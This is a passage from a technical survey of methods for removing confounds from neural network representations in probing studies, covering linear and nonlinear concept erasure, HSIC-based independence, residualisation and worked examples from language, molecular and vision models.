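None of these studies looked for encodings like the sign example, where reading the confound takes a nonlinear function of the activations. The evidence for such encodings comes from experiments, mostly on gender, that remove a concept linearly and then train a nonlinear classifier to recover it.

In the GloVe experiment with INLP, a small neural network still reached 85.0% accuracy after linear accuracy had fallen to chance. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, and it did no better than chance. But *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) reports 94.4% accuracy for the same kind of classifier on the same dataset after INLP. The difference may come from the classifier's settings, such as the width of the kernel, which strongly affect its results.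 A single nonlinear classifier scoring at chance is therefore weak evidence that no information about the confound remains.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) deleted a single direction from the same word vectors. Most of their nonlinear classifiers then scored between 93% and 98%, and a small neural network scored 97%. Their introduction reports over 99% nonlinear recovery after linear removal, but in their results that is the accuracy for the original vectors.

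Recovery is sometimes less complete. Iskander and colleagues tested whether a neural network could identify a tweet's dialect from its representation. Accuracy was 75.7% before removal with INLP and 62.3% after, compared with 50% for guessing.

High recovery doesn't prove that a network had a special nonlinear code for gender. The GloVe labels came from a single direction, so the original encoding was fully linear. A simpler explanation is that each class contains several clusters. Male-associated words might include military and sporting terms, and female-associated words might include terms for clothing and family. Linear removal can make the averages of the two classes match without making the clusters overlap, much as the four points in the sign example share a mean and remain apart. The distinction matters little for removing a confound, since a nonlinear classifier can detect the confound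 in either case.

### Linear removal in a larger space

One can extend linear removal by adding nonlinear functions of the activations as extra features and deleting directions from the expanded feature vector. For two activations, the features might be x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. In the sign example, these equal (s, sZ, 1, 1, Z). The confound Z now has its own direction, x₁x₂, which projection can delete.

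With thousands of activations, the feature list would be too long to write out. Kernel methods avoid writing it out by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are and equals the dot product of their feature lists. A polynomial kernel corresponds to a list of products of activations up to some degree, and a Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list. Ravfogel and colleagues approximated each list with 1,024 features. They then trained a linear classifier to predict gender from these features while adjusting a projection to make the classifier fail.

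The projected features may not correspond to any real representation. In the sign example, deletion leaves (s, sZ, 1, 1, 0), but no pair of activations produces these features, because the last must be the product of the first two. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to turn each original representation into a new one whose features were as close as possible to the projected ones.

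They trained new classifiers on these edited representations. In the table, the settings are numbers such as a polynomial's degree or a Gaussian's width.

| Kernel used for removal | Gender accuracy, same kernel and settings | Same kernel, different settings | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

The removal protected against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, but gave almost no protection against most other nonlinear classifiers. Combining several kernels didn't help, since the neural network again scored 97%. The exceptions were classifiers with a sigmoid kernel, which scored at chance after every kind of removal, and classifiers with an equal mix of all the kernels, which scored at chance after most kinds. Both also scored at chance after linear removal, so their failure isn't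 evidence that nonlinear removal protects better.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why this fails: deleting directions in the larger space stops only classifiers that are linear in that space. In the sign example, s and sZ remain among the features after the deletion, so a classifier that multiplies them recovers Z. Adding features leaves the same problem in the new space. The exception is when the features follow a roughly normal distribution, because zero covariance then implies independence.

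### Moving each representation to the boundary

Iskander and colleagues replaced the linear classifier in INLP with a small neural network. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), repeats two steps:

1. Train a network f to predict the confound. Its score f(X) is positive for one class, negative for the other, and zero on the boundary between them.
2. Move every representation towards the boundary, using X′ = X − f(X)∇f / ‖∇f‖², where the gradient ∇f is the direction in which the score rises fastest at X.

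If f is linear, the second step is INLP's projection. If f is a neural network, each representation moves in its own direction, so the method doesn't have to remove a whole dimension from the space. The edit uses f(X) rather than Z, so it can't add information about the confound to new data the way subtraction can.

One step may not remove the confound. If f has learned the product in the sign example, the formula moves (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5). The product is still positive for the first point and negative for the second, so the confound is as readable as before. Iskander and colleagues used networks that are linear within small regions, so a step reaches the boundary exactly unless it crosses into another region. But a newly trained network may find a different boundary, which is why the method repeats.

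They compared it with three other methods. They measured recovery with a Gaussian-kernel support vector machine for GloVe and a two-hidden-layer neural network for BERT's representations of biographies.

| Removal method | Gender accuracy, GloVe | Gender accuracy, BERT | Profession accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| INLP | 94.4% | 95.8% | 75.7% |
| RLACE | 92.5% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
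| Kernelized erasure | 96.2% | 97.4% | 78.2% |
| IGBP | 69.9% | 69.7% | 78.8% |

IGBP removed far more gender information than the others with little loss of profession accuracy. Still, 70% is well above chance, and the method has no guarantee against classifiers it did not train. *MANCE* (2026) adapts the approach by restricting each step to directions in which nearby representations vary, to keep the edited ones close to realistic values. It can also start with LEACE and a second closed-form step that targets differences in covariance, the kind of difference in the spread example.

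### Aiming for independence

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, tries to make the edited representation statistically independent of the confound, so that no classifier of any kind can do better than chance. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K contains the kernel similarity of every pair of representations, L contains the similarity of every pair of confound values, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when examples with similar representations also tend to have similar confound values.

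The sign example shows why the choice of kernel matters. With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, the average similarity is 0 both for pairs of statements with the same plausibility and for pairs with different plausibility, so HSIC is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two representations, the averages are 0.51 and 0.14, so HSIC detects the dependence. For a broad group of kernels that includes the Gaussian, HSIC is zero over the whole population only if the representation and the confound are independent.

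Simply minimising HSIC would allow a network to output the same vector for every input. Obliviator therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Train a network to transform the representations so that their HSIC with the confound falls, while their HSIC with the original representations and with the previous round's output stays high. A supervised version also keeps HSIC with the target labels high.
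2. Find functions of the result that relate strongly to the information worth keeping and have zero covariance with functions of the confound. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator by removing gender from representations of biographies and dialect from representations of two collections of tweets. They trained several nonlinear classifiers on each edited representation and reported the accuracy of the best one. With BERT, the most effective earlier method left accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator brought it close to chance in every case.

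This is good evidence, but not proof. Zero HSIC over the whole population would guarantee independence, but training only lowers an estimate from a finite sample and may settle on a poor solution.

Removing dialect also harmed sentiment prediction more when the sample was unbalanced than when it was balanced. In one test, African American English made up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. A probing study has this kind of imbalance when its confound is correlated with its target.

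Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, a paper from October 2026, use HSIC only to remove the confound and have a different way of preserving the rest. They train two networks together. An encoder turns X into an edited representation E, and a decoder tries to reconstruct X from E and the true value of Z. The training loss is

average of ‖X − decoder(E, Z)‖² + λ × HSIC(E, Z),

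where λ sets the weight on removal. The decoder gets Z separately, so E can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. In the sign example, the encoder could output s alone. The decoder would multiply s by Z to get the second activation, so the reconstruction would be perfect, and E would be independent of the confound.

The paper proves that such a solution is ideal if the reconstruction is exact, E is independent of Z, and everything else that X encodes is also independent of Z. E then contains no information about the confound, and as much information about X as any representation with no information about Z can. The absence of information about the confound is already assumed in the second condition, so the theorem adds only that nothing else is lost. Simai and colleagues make clear that the theorem describes the ideal solution and does not guarantee that training will reach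 it.

The third condition is the main difficulty for probing, because a confound is a concern precisely when it correlates with the target. If X encodes both the target and the confound Z, part of "everything else" depends on Z, and no method can remove all of the confound information while keeping all of the target information. In a simulation, weak dependence caused only small losses, but this offers little reassurance when the correlation is strong.

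The new method has the best experimental results so far. With BERT, it kept profession accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%, roughly chance. At the same gender accuracy, profession accuracy was 56% for unsupervised Obliviator and 61% for the supervised version. With a small Llama model, the new method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was 63%, so some gender information remained.

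The gap between the methods also affects how to interpret a drop in accuracy. Most of Obliviator's drop in profession accuracy was avoidable, since another method removed a similar amount of gender information and kept 18 more points. A researcher who had used only Obliviator might have concluded from the drop that BERT's information about professions depended heavily on gender.

### What nonlinear removal costs a probing study

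Researchers developed most of these methods for fairness, to produce representations that a later classifier can safely use. Nonlinear removal makes it harder to learn what the original representation contains, which is the goal of a probing study.

After a linear projection P, a linear probe's score is w·(PX) = (Pᵀw)·X, which is still a linear function of the original activations X. If the probe succeeds, the target was therefore linearly readable from X. Subtracting a function of the confound Z from X only adds a term in Z to the score. After a nonlinear transformation g, the score is w·g(X), which is generally not linear in X, so the probe's success no longer shows that the target was linearly readable.

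For example, suppose the target has the sign encoding, X = (s, sT). Every linear probe on X has an AUROC of 0.5. If the transformation outputs the product of the two activations, a linear probe on the result has an AUROC of 1. The transformation then performs the nonlinear computation that researchers choose linear probes to avoid.

This is close to guaranteed with supervised Obliviator, because its training uses the target labels and rewards representations that reveal them. The unsupervised version and the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues don't use those labels, but they can still rearrange information so that the target is easier to read. A transformation can also change a linearly readable target into a form that a linear probe misses, and the probe's low score would then wrongly suggest that the target depended on the confound.

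A linear probe on nonlinearly edited activations is in effect a nonlinear probe on the original ones. It should therefore be compared with a nonlinear probe on the original activations, and its success supports only the claim that the information was present in some form, which is weaker than the claim that it was linearly encoded. For researchers who need the stronger claim, whether to remove the confound nonlinearly depends on whether a linear target probe can use any of the confound information that linear removal leaves behind.

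One compromise is to keep the edit linear but choose it with a nonlinear test. In the sign example, deleting either activation removes all information about Z, because neither s nor sZ on its own reveals anything about Z. LEACE would not delete either one, because their covariance with Z is already zero. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) implements the compromise by searching for a projection that makes the classes' distributions match, not just their means. A linear probe on the projected activations is still a linear probe on the original ones. The drawback is that the projection may have to delete many dimensions, each of which may also have carried information about the target. In the paper's experiments, the confound became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions.

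## How leftover confound information raises the target probe's accuracy

If a new classifier can still predict the confound Z after removal, the representations still contain some information about Z. Whether this information raises the target probe's accuracy depends on how strongly the target is associated with Z and whether this type of probe can extract the information.

For a confound with two values, the effect of the first factor is easy to calculate. Suppose a probe's score contains leftover information about Z and nothing else that bears on T. Let A be the AUROC of this score when it is used to predict Z. Now take a random positive example of the target and a random negative one. If only the positive example has Z = 1, the probe ranks the pair correctly with probability A. If only the negative example has Z = 1, the probability is 1 − A, and if both have the same Z, it is 0.5. Averaging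 over all pairs gives

AUROC for T = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)(A − 0.5),

where p₁ is the share of positive examples with Z = 1 and p₀ is the share of negative ones.

Three of the four true statements about Paris are plausible, and one of the four false ones is, so p₁ − p₀ is 0.5. If the leftover information predicts plausibility with an AUROC of 0.8, it can give a truth probe an AUROC of 0.65. If it predicts plausibility perfectly, the truth probe gets 0.75, which is the confound-only baseline. If truth and plausibility were unrelated, the truth probe would stay at 0.5 however much plausibility information remained.

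The baseline is also an upper limit on the probe's accuracy for more complicated confounds. Suppose X is related to T only through Z, meaning that among examples with the same Z, X is unrelated to T. Then no probe on X can predict T better than the best possible model that receives Z itself. This limit holds only if that model can use any function of Z, not just a linear one.

A probe can also use the confound without becoming more accurate. Klein trained probes to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies. Erasing gender barely changed the probes' AUROC, which was already close to 1. But swapping the person's gender shifted the score by 22% of the gap between the two professions before erasure, and by 7% afterward.

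The table shows the effect of the second factor, the kind of probe. Its entries hold when X is related to T only through Z, the target has two classes and the removal is exact. "No gain" means that the probe's average loss is no lower than that of the best constant guess.

| Confound | What the removal does | Linear target probe | Nonlinear target probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | Gives both values the same average X | No gain | Can gain, up to the baseline |
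| A number | Removes only the straight-line trend | Can gain, up to the baseline | Can gain, up to the baseline |
| A number or several categories | Gives every value of Z the same average X | No gain | Can gain, up to the baseline |

### A confound with two values

The first "no gain" in the table has a short proof. Take truth as the target and plausibility as the confound.

1. After the removal, plausible and implausible statements have the same mean representation, μ.
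2. The true statements are a mixture of plausible and implausible ones. Because X is related to truth only through plausibility, the plausible true statements have the same mean as all plausible statements, which is μ. The implausible true statements also have a mean of μ, so the mean of the whole mixture is μ, whatever the proportions.
3. The same argument gives the false statements a mean of μ. The two classes of the target therefore have equal means, and Cov(X, T) = 0.
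4. By the theorem in *LEACE*, applied to T instead of Z, no linear probe for T can then have a lower convex loss than the best constant guess.

This proof justifies the usual inference from residualising when the confound has two values and the removal is accurate. In that case, if a linear probe still predicts the target on new data with lower loss than a constant guess, X contains information about T beyond what it contains about Z. The proof doesn't show how much of the probe's performance comes from that extra information. It also doesn't cover a probe that combines genuine target information with a confound that can still be read when the target value is fixed.

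The guarantee concerns loss, but researchers usually report AUROC or accuracy. Suppose that after the removal, one activation is 0 for every implausible statement. For plausible statements, it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%, so the average is 0 in both groups. The negative of this activation still predicts plausibility with an AUROC of 0.9. If truth and plausibility are each evenly split and agree in 90% of cases, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82 for truth.

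Logistic regression would give this activation a weight of zero with unlimited data, but with a finite sample the weight is usually slightly positive or negative. AUROC depends on the weight's sign but not its size, so the probe's AUROC is 0.82 with one sign and 0.18 with the other, even though its loss is almost the same as a constant guess's. An AUROC that swings from well above 0.5 to well below it between random splits would be a warning of this problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), on the analysis of brain scans, makes the related point that linear classifiers can extract nonlinear information, so their success does not show that the underlying representation is linear.

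There is also a guarantee for accuracy, but it requires a stronger assumption. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers a dataset split evenly between the two values of Z, in which no linear classifier predicts Z with an accuracy above 50% plus some small margin ε. It proves that the decisions of any two-class linear probe are then nearly independent of Z, because the probe's answer can be used as a guess about Z. Suppose Z is whether a statement is plausible. If the probe said "true" for 60% of plausible statements and 50% of implausible ones, treating "true" as "plausible" would be right 55% of the time. If no linear classifier can exceed 52%, the two rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

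ε can be large even when the means are equal. A threshold on the comma feature identified plausibility with 74.5% accuracy after subtraction, so the rates could differ by 49 points in that case. A researcher who plans to report accuracy should therefore check how accurately a linear classifier with a freely chosen threshold predicts Z.

### A confound with many values

Linear removal is much weaker when the confound is a number. Suppose prompts are short, medium or long with equal probability, coded as Z = −1, 0 and 1. A model fails on short prompts because they are vague and on long ones because they are complicated, but succeeds on medium ones. The target T is 1 when the model fails. The model has two activations, equal to Z and Z², which are related to failure only through prompt length.

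| Prompt | Z | X = (Z, Z²) | X after linear removal | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Long | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The covariance between Z² and Z is E[Z³] − E[Z²]E[Z]. Both terms are zero, so subtraction fits a slope of 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. It therefore removes the first and leaves the second unchanged. Mean-covariance projection and LEACE do the same. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 on the second activation then predicts failure with 100% accuracy, although it uses only information about length.

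Two common checks miss the problem. A linear regression on the residualised activations cannot predict length, because Z² has zero covariance with Z. A linear model that predicts failure from length has an AUROC of 0.5, because its score rises or falls steadily with length while failures lie at both ends. The removal would therefore seem to have worked, and length would seem not to predict failure, so a researcher with a perfect probe would wrongly conclude that the network represents failure separately from length.

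The proof for two values does not apply because the three kinds of prompt still have different means. Removing a straight-line trend makes all the means equal only if they originally lay on a straight line, spaced in proportion to the values of Z. This is always true with two values, but may not be with more, because the network may encode the confound along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the number of characters in a line of text.

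A decision tree that receives only length exposes the problem, because it can learn that both extremes of length mean failure and so predict T perfectly. The nonlinear length-only models in Di Cicco's study of coding tasks are valuable for this reason. None did better than 0.657, so a curved function of length is unlikely to explain the residualised probe's 0.842.

Some evidence also suggests that curved relationships cause problems for linear models in practice. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) tested a related adjustment using regressions that did not match the process that generated the data. A linear learner's predictions still varied with the confound among examples with the same outcome. Additive models, which can fit a separate curve for each variable, reduced this dependence.

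### Removing the average for every value

The direct remedy is to subtract the average representation for each value of Z, not just the trend:

X′ = X − E[X | Z].

In the three-valued example, the averages are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and subtracting them leaves (0, 0) for every prompt. Nothing remains for the probe to use, which is the right result because X held only length.

This subtraction removes the covariance with every function of Z, including Z², whether Z is above some threshold, and any other curve or step. For a function g(Z),

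Cov(X′, g(Z)) = E[X′ g(Z)] = E[E[X′ | Z] g(Z)] = 0.

The first step holds because X′ has an average of zero. The second takes the average separately for each value of Z. Among examples with the same Z, g(Z) is constant, so it can be moved outside the average, leaving E[X′ | Z], which is zero by construction. If X is related to T only through Z, the positive and negative examples of the target also both have a mean X′ of zero. By the earlier proof, a linear probe then gains nothing.

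When the confound Z is a number with many possible values, such as prompt length in tokens, researchers can group the values into bins and subtract each bin's average. They can also treat the bins as categories and erase them with LEACE, as with the length bands for the circular encoding. LEACE doesn't require the value of Z for later examples, but each extra direction it deletes may also have carried information about the target.

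Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, suggest estimating E[X | Z] with a polynomial or a flexible model such as a random forest, fitted on the training data alone. They warn that a model that is too powerful will overfit, explaining chance variation in X and removing signal unrelated to the confound. Bin averages can overfit in the same way. If each bin has only one training example, the training residuals are all zero. If each has five, subtracting the averages removes about a fifth of the variation unrelated to length.

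Wide bins remove too little, because differences in length within each bin remain. Suppose an activation exactly equals length, and lengths are spread evenly over some range. After we subtract the averages of k equal bins, the activation encodes only a prompt's position within its bin, but it still explains 1/k² of the variance in length, which is 11% with three bins and 1% with ten. Including length itself in the regression, alongside the bins, removes this remainder.

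Subtracting even a perfect estimate of E[X | Z] leaves differences in the spread or shape of X across values of Z, which a nonlinear probe can use. It also leaves any part of the confound that the label Z doesn't capture. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) gives an example with a reward model, which scores answers by how good they seem. The target was whether code was correct, and the confound was its formatting. The reward model preferred the correct solution 50.7% of the time when that solution was terse and the buggy one had comments, and 61.5% of the time when the correct one had the comments instead. Subtracting the part of the score that a set of surface features predicted cut this gap from 10.8 percentage points to 3.7. None of the corrections for length alone closed it.

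The fuller correction did not work reliably on new kinds of formatting either. Across three other styles of edit, it weakened the effect of one, overcorrected for another and strengthened the effect of the third. This experiment adjusted a single score rather than a representation, but unlike most probing studies, it measured how much accuracy on the target changes when only the confound changes.

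### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can still recover the confound Z after linear removal has made the average activations equal across values of Z. For example, a small neural network can compute Z from the sign encoding X = (s, sZ). If T agrees with Z in 90% of cases, the network can predict T with 90% accuracy using only Z, while a linear probe on the same activations would have an AUROC of 0.5. A researcher might take this difference as evidence that the model represents the target nonlinearly, when the model encodes only the confound that way.

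Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, measured this kind of false success in models that predict properties of molecules. The confound was composition, meaning the share of each of five elements plus the number of atoms. Steier regressed the representations of 2,000 small organic molecules on composition, fitting the regression on the training data in each fold, and subtracted the predictions. The target was the average mass of a molecule's atoms, which depends on composition alone, so a probe free of the confound would have an R² of about zero.

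| Model | Linear probe, R² | Boosted trees, R² |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on small molecules only | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Steier attributes their performance to nonlinear functions of composition that remain in the residuals, from which the trees reconstruct the target. However, Steier used subtraction, which can itself add confound information for a nonlinear probe to find. None of the study's twelve checks separates these two causes, though in both cases the trees' performance comes from the confound.

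Steier recommends linear probes for residualised representations because they correctly found nothing. But they were bound to score about zero on this target. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the elements' shares, so it is a linear function of the confound, composition, and subtraction removes its covariance with every activation. A target that depends nonlinearly on composition, like Z² in the example with prompts, could have survived the subtraction.

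This matters for Steier's main results, which concern the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between two of a molecule's electron orbitals. Composition explained 39% of its variance in a linear regression. After the subtraction, linear probes explained between 8% and 53%, depending on the model. Steier attributes this to how the atoms are arranged, but some of it could come from nonlinear effects of composition, which the linear baseline would not reveal.

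A further test avoids this problem by comparing isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A linear classifier took the difference between two isomers' representations and predicted which molecule had the larger gap. Its accuracy was 94.6% for PaiNN, the best of the models, and 66.5% for the weakest. Two isomers have the same Z, so removing the confound subtracts the same vector from both representations and leaves their difference unchanged. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the removal worked, and it is better evidence that the models represent arrangement than any score on the residuals.

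Chyzhyk and colleagues report a less clear-cut case outside neural networks. They predicted the incomes of 8,556 people from social, demographic and mental health data, with educational qualifications as the confound. They used random forests to predict income and to estimate what qualifications explained. Removing the confound lowered the average error from 0.79 to 0.77, compared with 0.93 for a model trained on shuffled incomes. When they tested on groups chosen so that income and qualifications were unrelated, the predictions were not significantly better than chance.

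Chyzhyk and colleagues suggest that the removal may have added information about qualifications. The balanced test supports this only weakly. Its average error was 0.85, against 0.94 with shuffled incomes, but the standard deviation across test sets was 0.13. There could still be a real relationship that the test was too noisy to confirm.

Few other experiments measure the gain in target accuracy directly. Hamdan and colleagues measured it for subtraction, using shuffled features and treating the target as its own confound. Studies of projection usually report how well a nonlinear classifier recovers the confound, not how much a target probe would gain. No published study appears to have measured that gain for a nonlinear probe on a language model's activations after a projection, and Klein tested only linear probes. In these cases, the confound-only baseline sets an upper limit on the accuracy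 that leftover information could supply by itself, but it doesn't show how much of that information a probe uses.

### Targets with more than two classes

A linear probe for a target with several classes computes one linear score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, which can be enough to recover a confound that no single linear score reveals.

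Ravfogel and colleagues show this with four clusters of points, one in each quarter of a plane, with the two values of the confound in alternate quarters. The sign encoding has exactly this layout. A four-class probe with the weights below identifies each kind of statement without error:

| Kind of statement | X = (s, sZ) | Weights for this class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, plausible | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
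| Plain, implausible | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Negated, plausible | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated, implausible | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Every statement scores 2 for its own class and 0 or −2 for the others. The predicted class then shows whether a statement is plausible, even though each of the four scores has the same average for plausible and implausible statements.

If the kind of statement is the target, leftover plausibility information also raises accuracy. A probe that could tell only whether a statement contained "not" would choose the right class half the time, while a probe that also uses the leftover plausibility information is always right. This is consistent with the covariance proof, which holds for any number of target classes but only if X is related to the target solely through the confound. Here X also contains s, and the probe needs both s and the plausibility information.

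Ravfogel and colleagues proved a general version. If a set of boundaries divides the space into regions that each contain only one value of Z, the predictions of some multiclass linear classifier reveal Z almost completely. To test this, they used RLACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. Next, they trained a multiclass linear classifier together with a second classifier that predicted gender from the first one's output. With four to eight classes, the predicted labels revealed almost all of the gender information.

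Those labels did not correspond to professions, because the training optimized them only to reveal gender. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish two professions, using 15 random pairs, the predictions revealed much less about gender. The result for the gender-revealing labels shows what a multiclass linear probe could extract, but training on a normal target will usually encourage this less.

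*LEACE* reports results for an ordinary profession classifier on the same kind of data. It measures the gender gap, which is how much more often the classifier recognised a profession for one gender than for the other, combined over all professions. Before gender was erased, accuracy was 79.3% and the gap was 0.198. After erasure, accuracy was 77.3% and the gap was 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, most of the way back to its original size.

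The refitted classifier may have gained accuracy by using leftover gender information or by adapting to the other changes that the erasure made. The wider gap suggests that leftover gender information explains at least part of the gain. A probing study always trains its target probe after the removal, so the refitted figures are the relevant ones. They also suggest that gender can return by routes other than the choice of the highest score. LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women over the whole dataset, so these averages can still differ within a profession.

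## What goes wrong when the target and the confound are correlated

When the target T and the confound Z are correlated, removing Z by giving its groups the same average representation over the whole dataset makes their averages differ within the classes of T. This happens even if the removal is exact and the network encodes both properties linearly.

Suppose T is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and Z is 1 for plausible statements and −1 for implausible ones. Half the statements are true, half are plausible, and the two labels agree in 90% of cases, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The network has a separate activation for each property, so its representation X is (T, Z) plus a little independent noise. A probe with weights (1, 0) would use only the truth activation.

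Ignoring noise, any linear score has the form aT + bZ, and its covariance with Z is 0.8a + b. Linear guardedness requires this covariance to be zero, so b = −0.8a. The only score left after removal, up to scale, is T − 0.8Z, whether the removal uses subtraction, mean projection or LEACE.

| Kind of statement | Share | T | Z | T − 0.8Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, plausible | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
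| True, implausible | 5% | 1 | −1 | 1.8 |
| False, plausible | 5% | −1 | 1 | −1.8 |
| False, implausible | 45% | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The score left after the removal is T − 0.8Z, which penalises plausibility, so a true statement scores 0.2 if it is plausible and 1.8 if it is not. Since 90% of true statements are plausible, their average score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36. The average for false statements is −0.36, so the gap between the class means is 0.72, compared with 2 for T alone. A difference-of-means probe on the original activations would have scored statements by T + 0.8Z, so for that probe the removal replaces a bonus for plausibility with a penalty of the same size.

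With very little noise, the projection doesn't lower AUROC, because every true statement still scores higher than every false one. With more noise, the smaller gap between their scores does lower it. If the noise in each activation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the clean score T has an AUROC of 0.998, while the score that remains after a projection has an AUROC of only 0.73. Most of the loss comes from comparisons between a plausible true statement and an implausible false one. These make up 81% of all true–false pairs, and the two scores in each pair are now only 0.4 apart before noise.

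Suppose the target T and the confound Z are each split evenly between +1 and −1, with a correlation of r. The score left after removing the confound is T − rZ. The two common kinds of statement, in which T and Z agree, have scores 2(1 − r) apart. This gap is 1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.1 at a correlation of 0.95.

### Why no linear removal can avoid this

A cleverer projection would not help. He and colleagues proved this for a target and a confound that have two values each and are associated. If the confound is linearly guarded over the whole dataset, any linear score whose average differs between the two target classes must also have an average that depends on the confound within at least one of those classes.

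The proof uses the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into a part within groups and a part between them. For any score s,

Cov(s, Z) = average of Cov(s, Z) within each class of T + q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)(z₁ − z₀).

Here q is the share of positive examples, s₁ and s₀ are the average scores of the positive and negative examples, and z₁ and z₀ are their average values of Z.

1. Linear guardedness makes the left side zero.
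2. If the score does not depend on Z within a class, the first term on the right is zero as well.
3. The last term must then also be zero. Both classes occur, so q(1 − q) is above zero. T and Z are associated, so z₁ − z₀ is not zero. Therefore s₁ = s₀, and the score's average is the same for true and false statements.

In the example, the clean score T has a covariance of 0.8 with Z, all of it from the last term (0.25 × 2 × 1.6). This covariance exists only because true statements tend to be plausible, but guardedness still requires it to be zero. For T − 0.8Z, the last term is 0.25 × 0.72 × 1.6 = 0.288, and a covariance of −0.288 within the classes cancels it. Any information about truth that remains in the class means must therefore come with a dependence on plausibility within the classes that cancels the last term.

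Applying the same formula to the whole representation shows which part of the deleted direction comes from the target. In the example, Cov(X, Z) is (0, 0.36) + (0.8, 0.64) = (0.8, 1). The first term is the covariance between the activations and plausibility among statements with the same truth value, and it involves only the second activation. The second term points along the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. A removal fitted to the whole dataset deletes the direction of the sum, which is tilted towards this difference.

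Nonlinear removal faces the same conflict. He and colleagues show that if the edited representation is fully independent of a confound Z that is associated with the target T, no score computed from it can both carry information about T and be independent of Z at fixed T. Obliviator aims to make the representation fully independent of the confound. Researchers who study fairness in classification already knew this conflict as one between "independence" and "separation".

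A correlation of zero removes the conflict, but it doesn't guarantee a probe free of the confound. Even with zero correlation, an activation equal to TZ, like the one in the sign encoding, is independent of plausibility over the whole dataset but equal to plausibility among true statements.

### Faces and chest radiographs

He and colleagues measured these effects in vision models whose representations had 768 activations. To measure within-class leakage, they trained classifiers to predict the confound from the edited representation and the target label, then computed the AUROC only among images with the same target value. A score of 0.5 would mean that the representation gave these classifiers no information about the confound beyond the target label.

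Their broader test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling as the target and high cheekbones as the confound, and fitted LEACE for each pair in four models. After LEACE, the average within-class AUROC was still between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model, and more than 90% of the original above-chance leakage remained.

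Most of that leakage has little to do with the theorem, because a small neural network recovered it from nonlinear traces that linear removal leaves behind in any case. For a linear target probe, the relevant figures are those for linear classifiers, which are much lower. For CLIP, one of the models, logistic regression reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The theorem predicts this increase with association, although estimation error also contributes to these numbers.

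Removing the confound reduced the target probe's performance only slightly for most pairs. For a linear probe, the loss came mainly from comparisons between images that differed in both attributes, as in the example. These comparisons lowered the AUROC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and by 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third of pairs. Even in that third, the association was typically weak. The share of images with the target attribute differed by an average of 23 percentage points between the confound's two groups, compared with 80 points in the example with truth and plausibility.

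A medical dataset came much closer to the example. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by draining the air through a chest tube. In 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. The target was the pneumothorax and the confound was the tube, a known shortcut for classifiers meant to detect the disease. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, a model trained on radiographs. The last column shows results for a remedy that removes information about the tube from the representations separately within each diagnosis.

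| | Original | After LEACE | After within-class removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pneumothorax probe, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Same probe, pneumothorax with a tube against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Same probe, pneumothorax without a tube against images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
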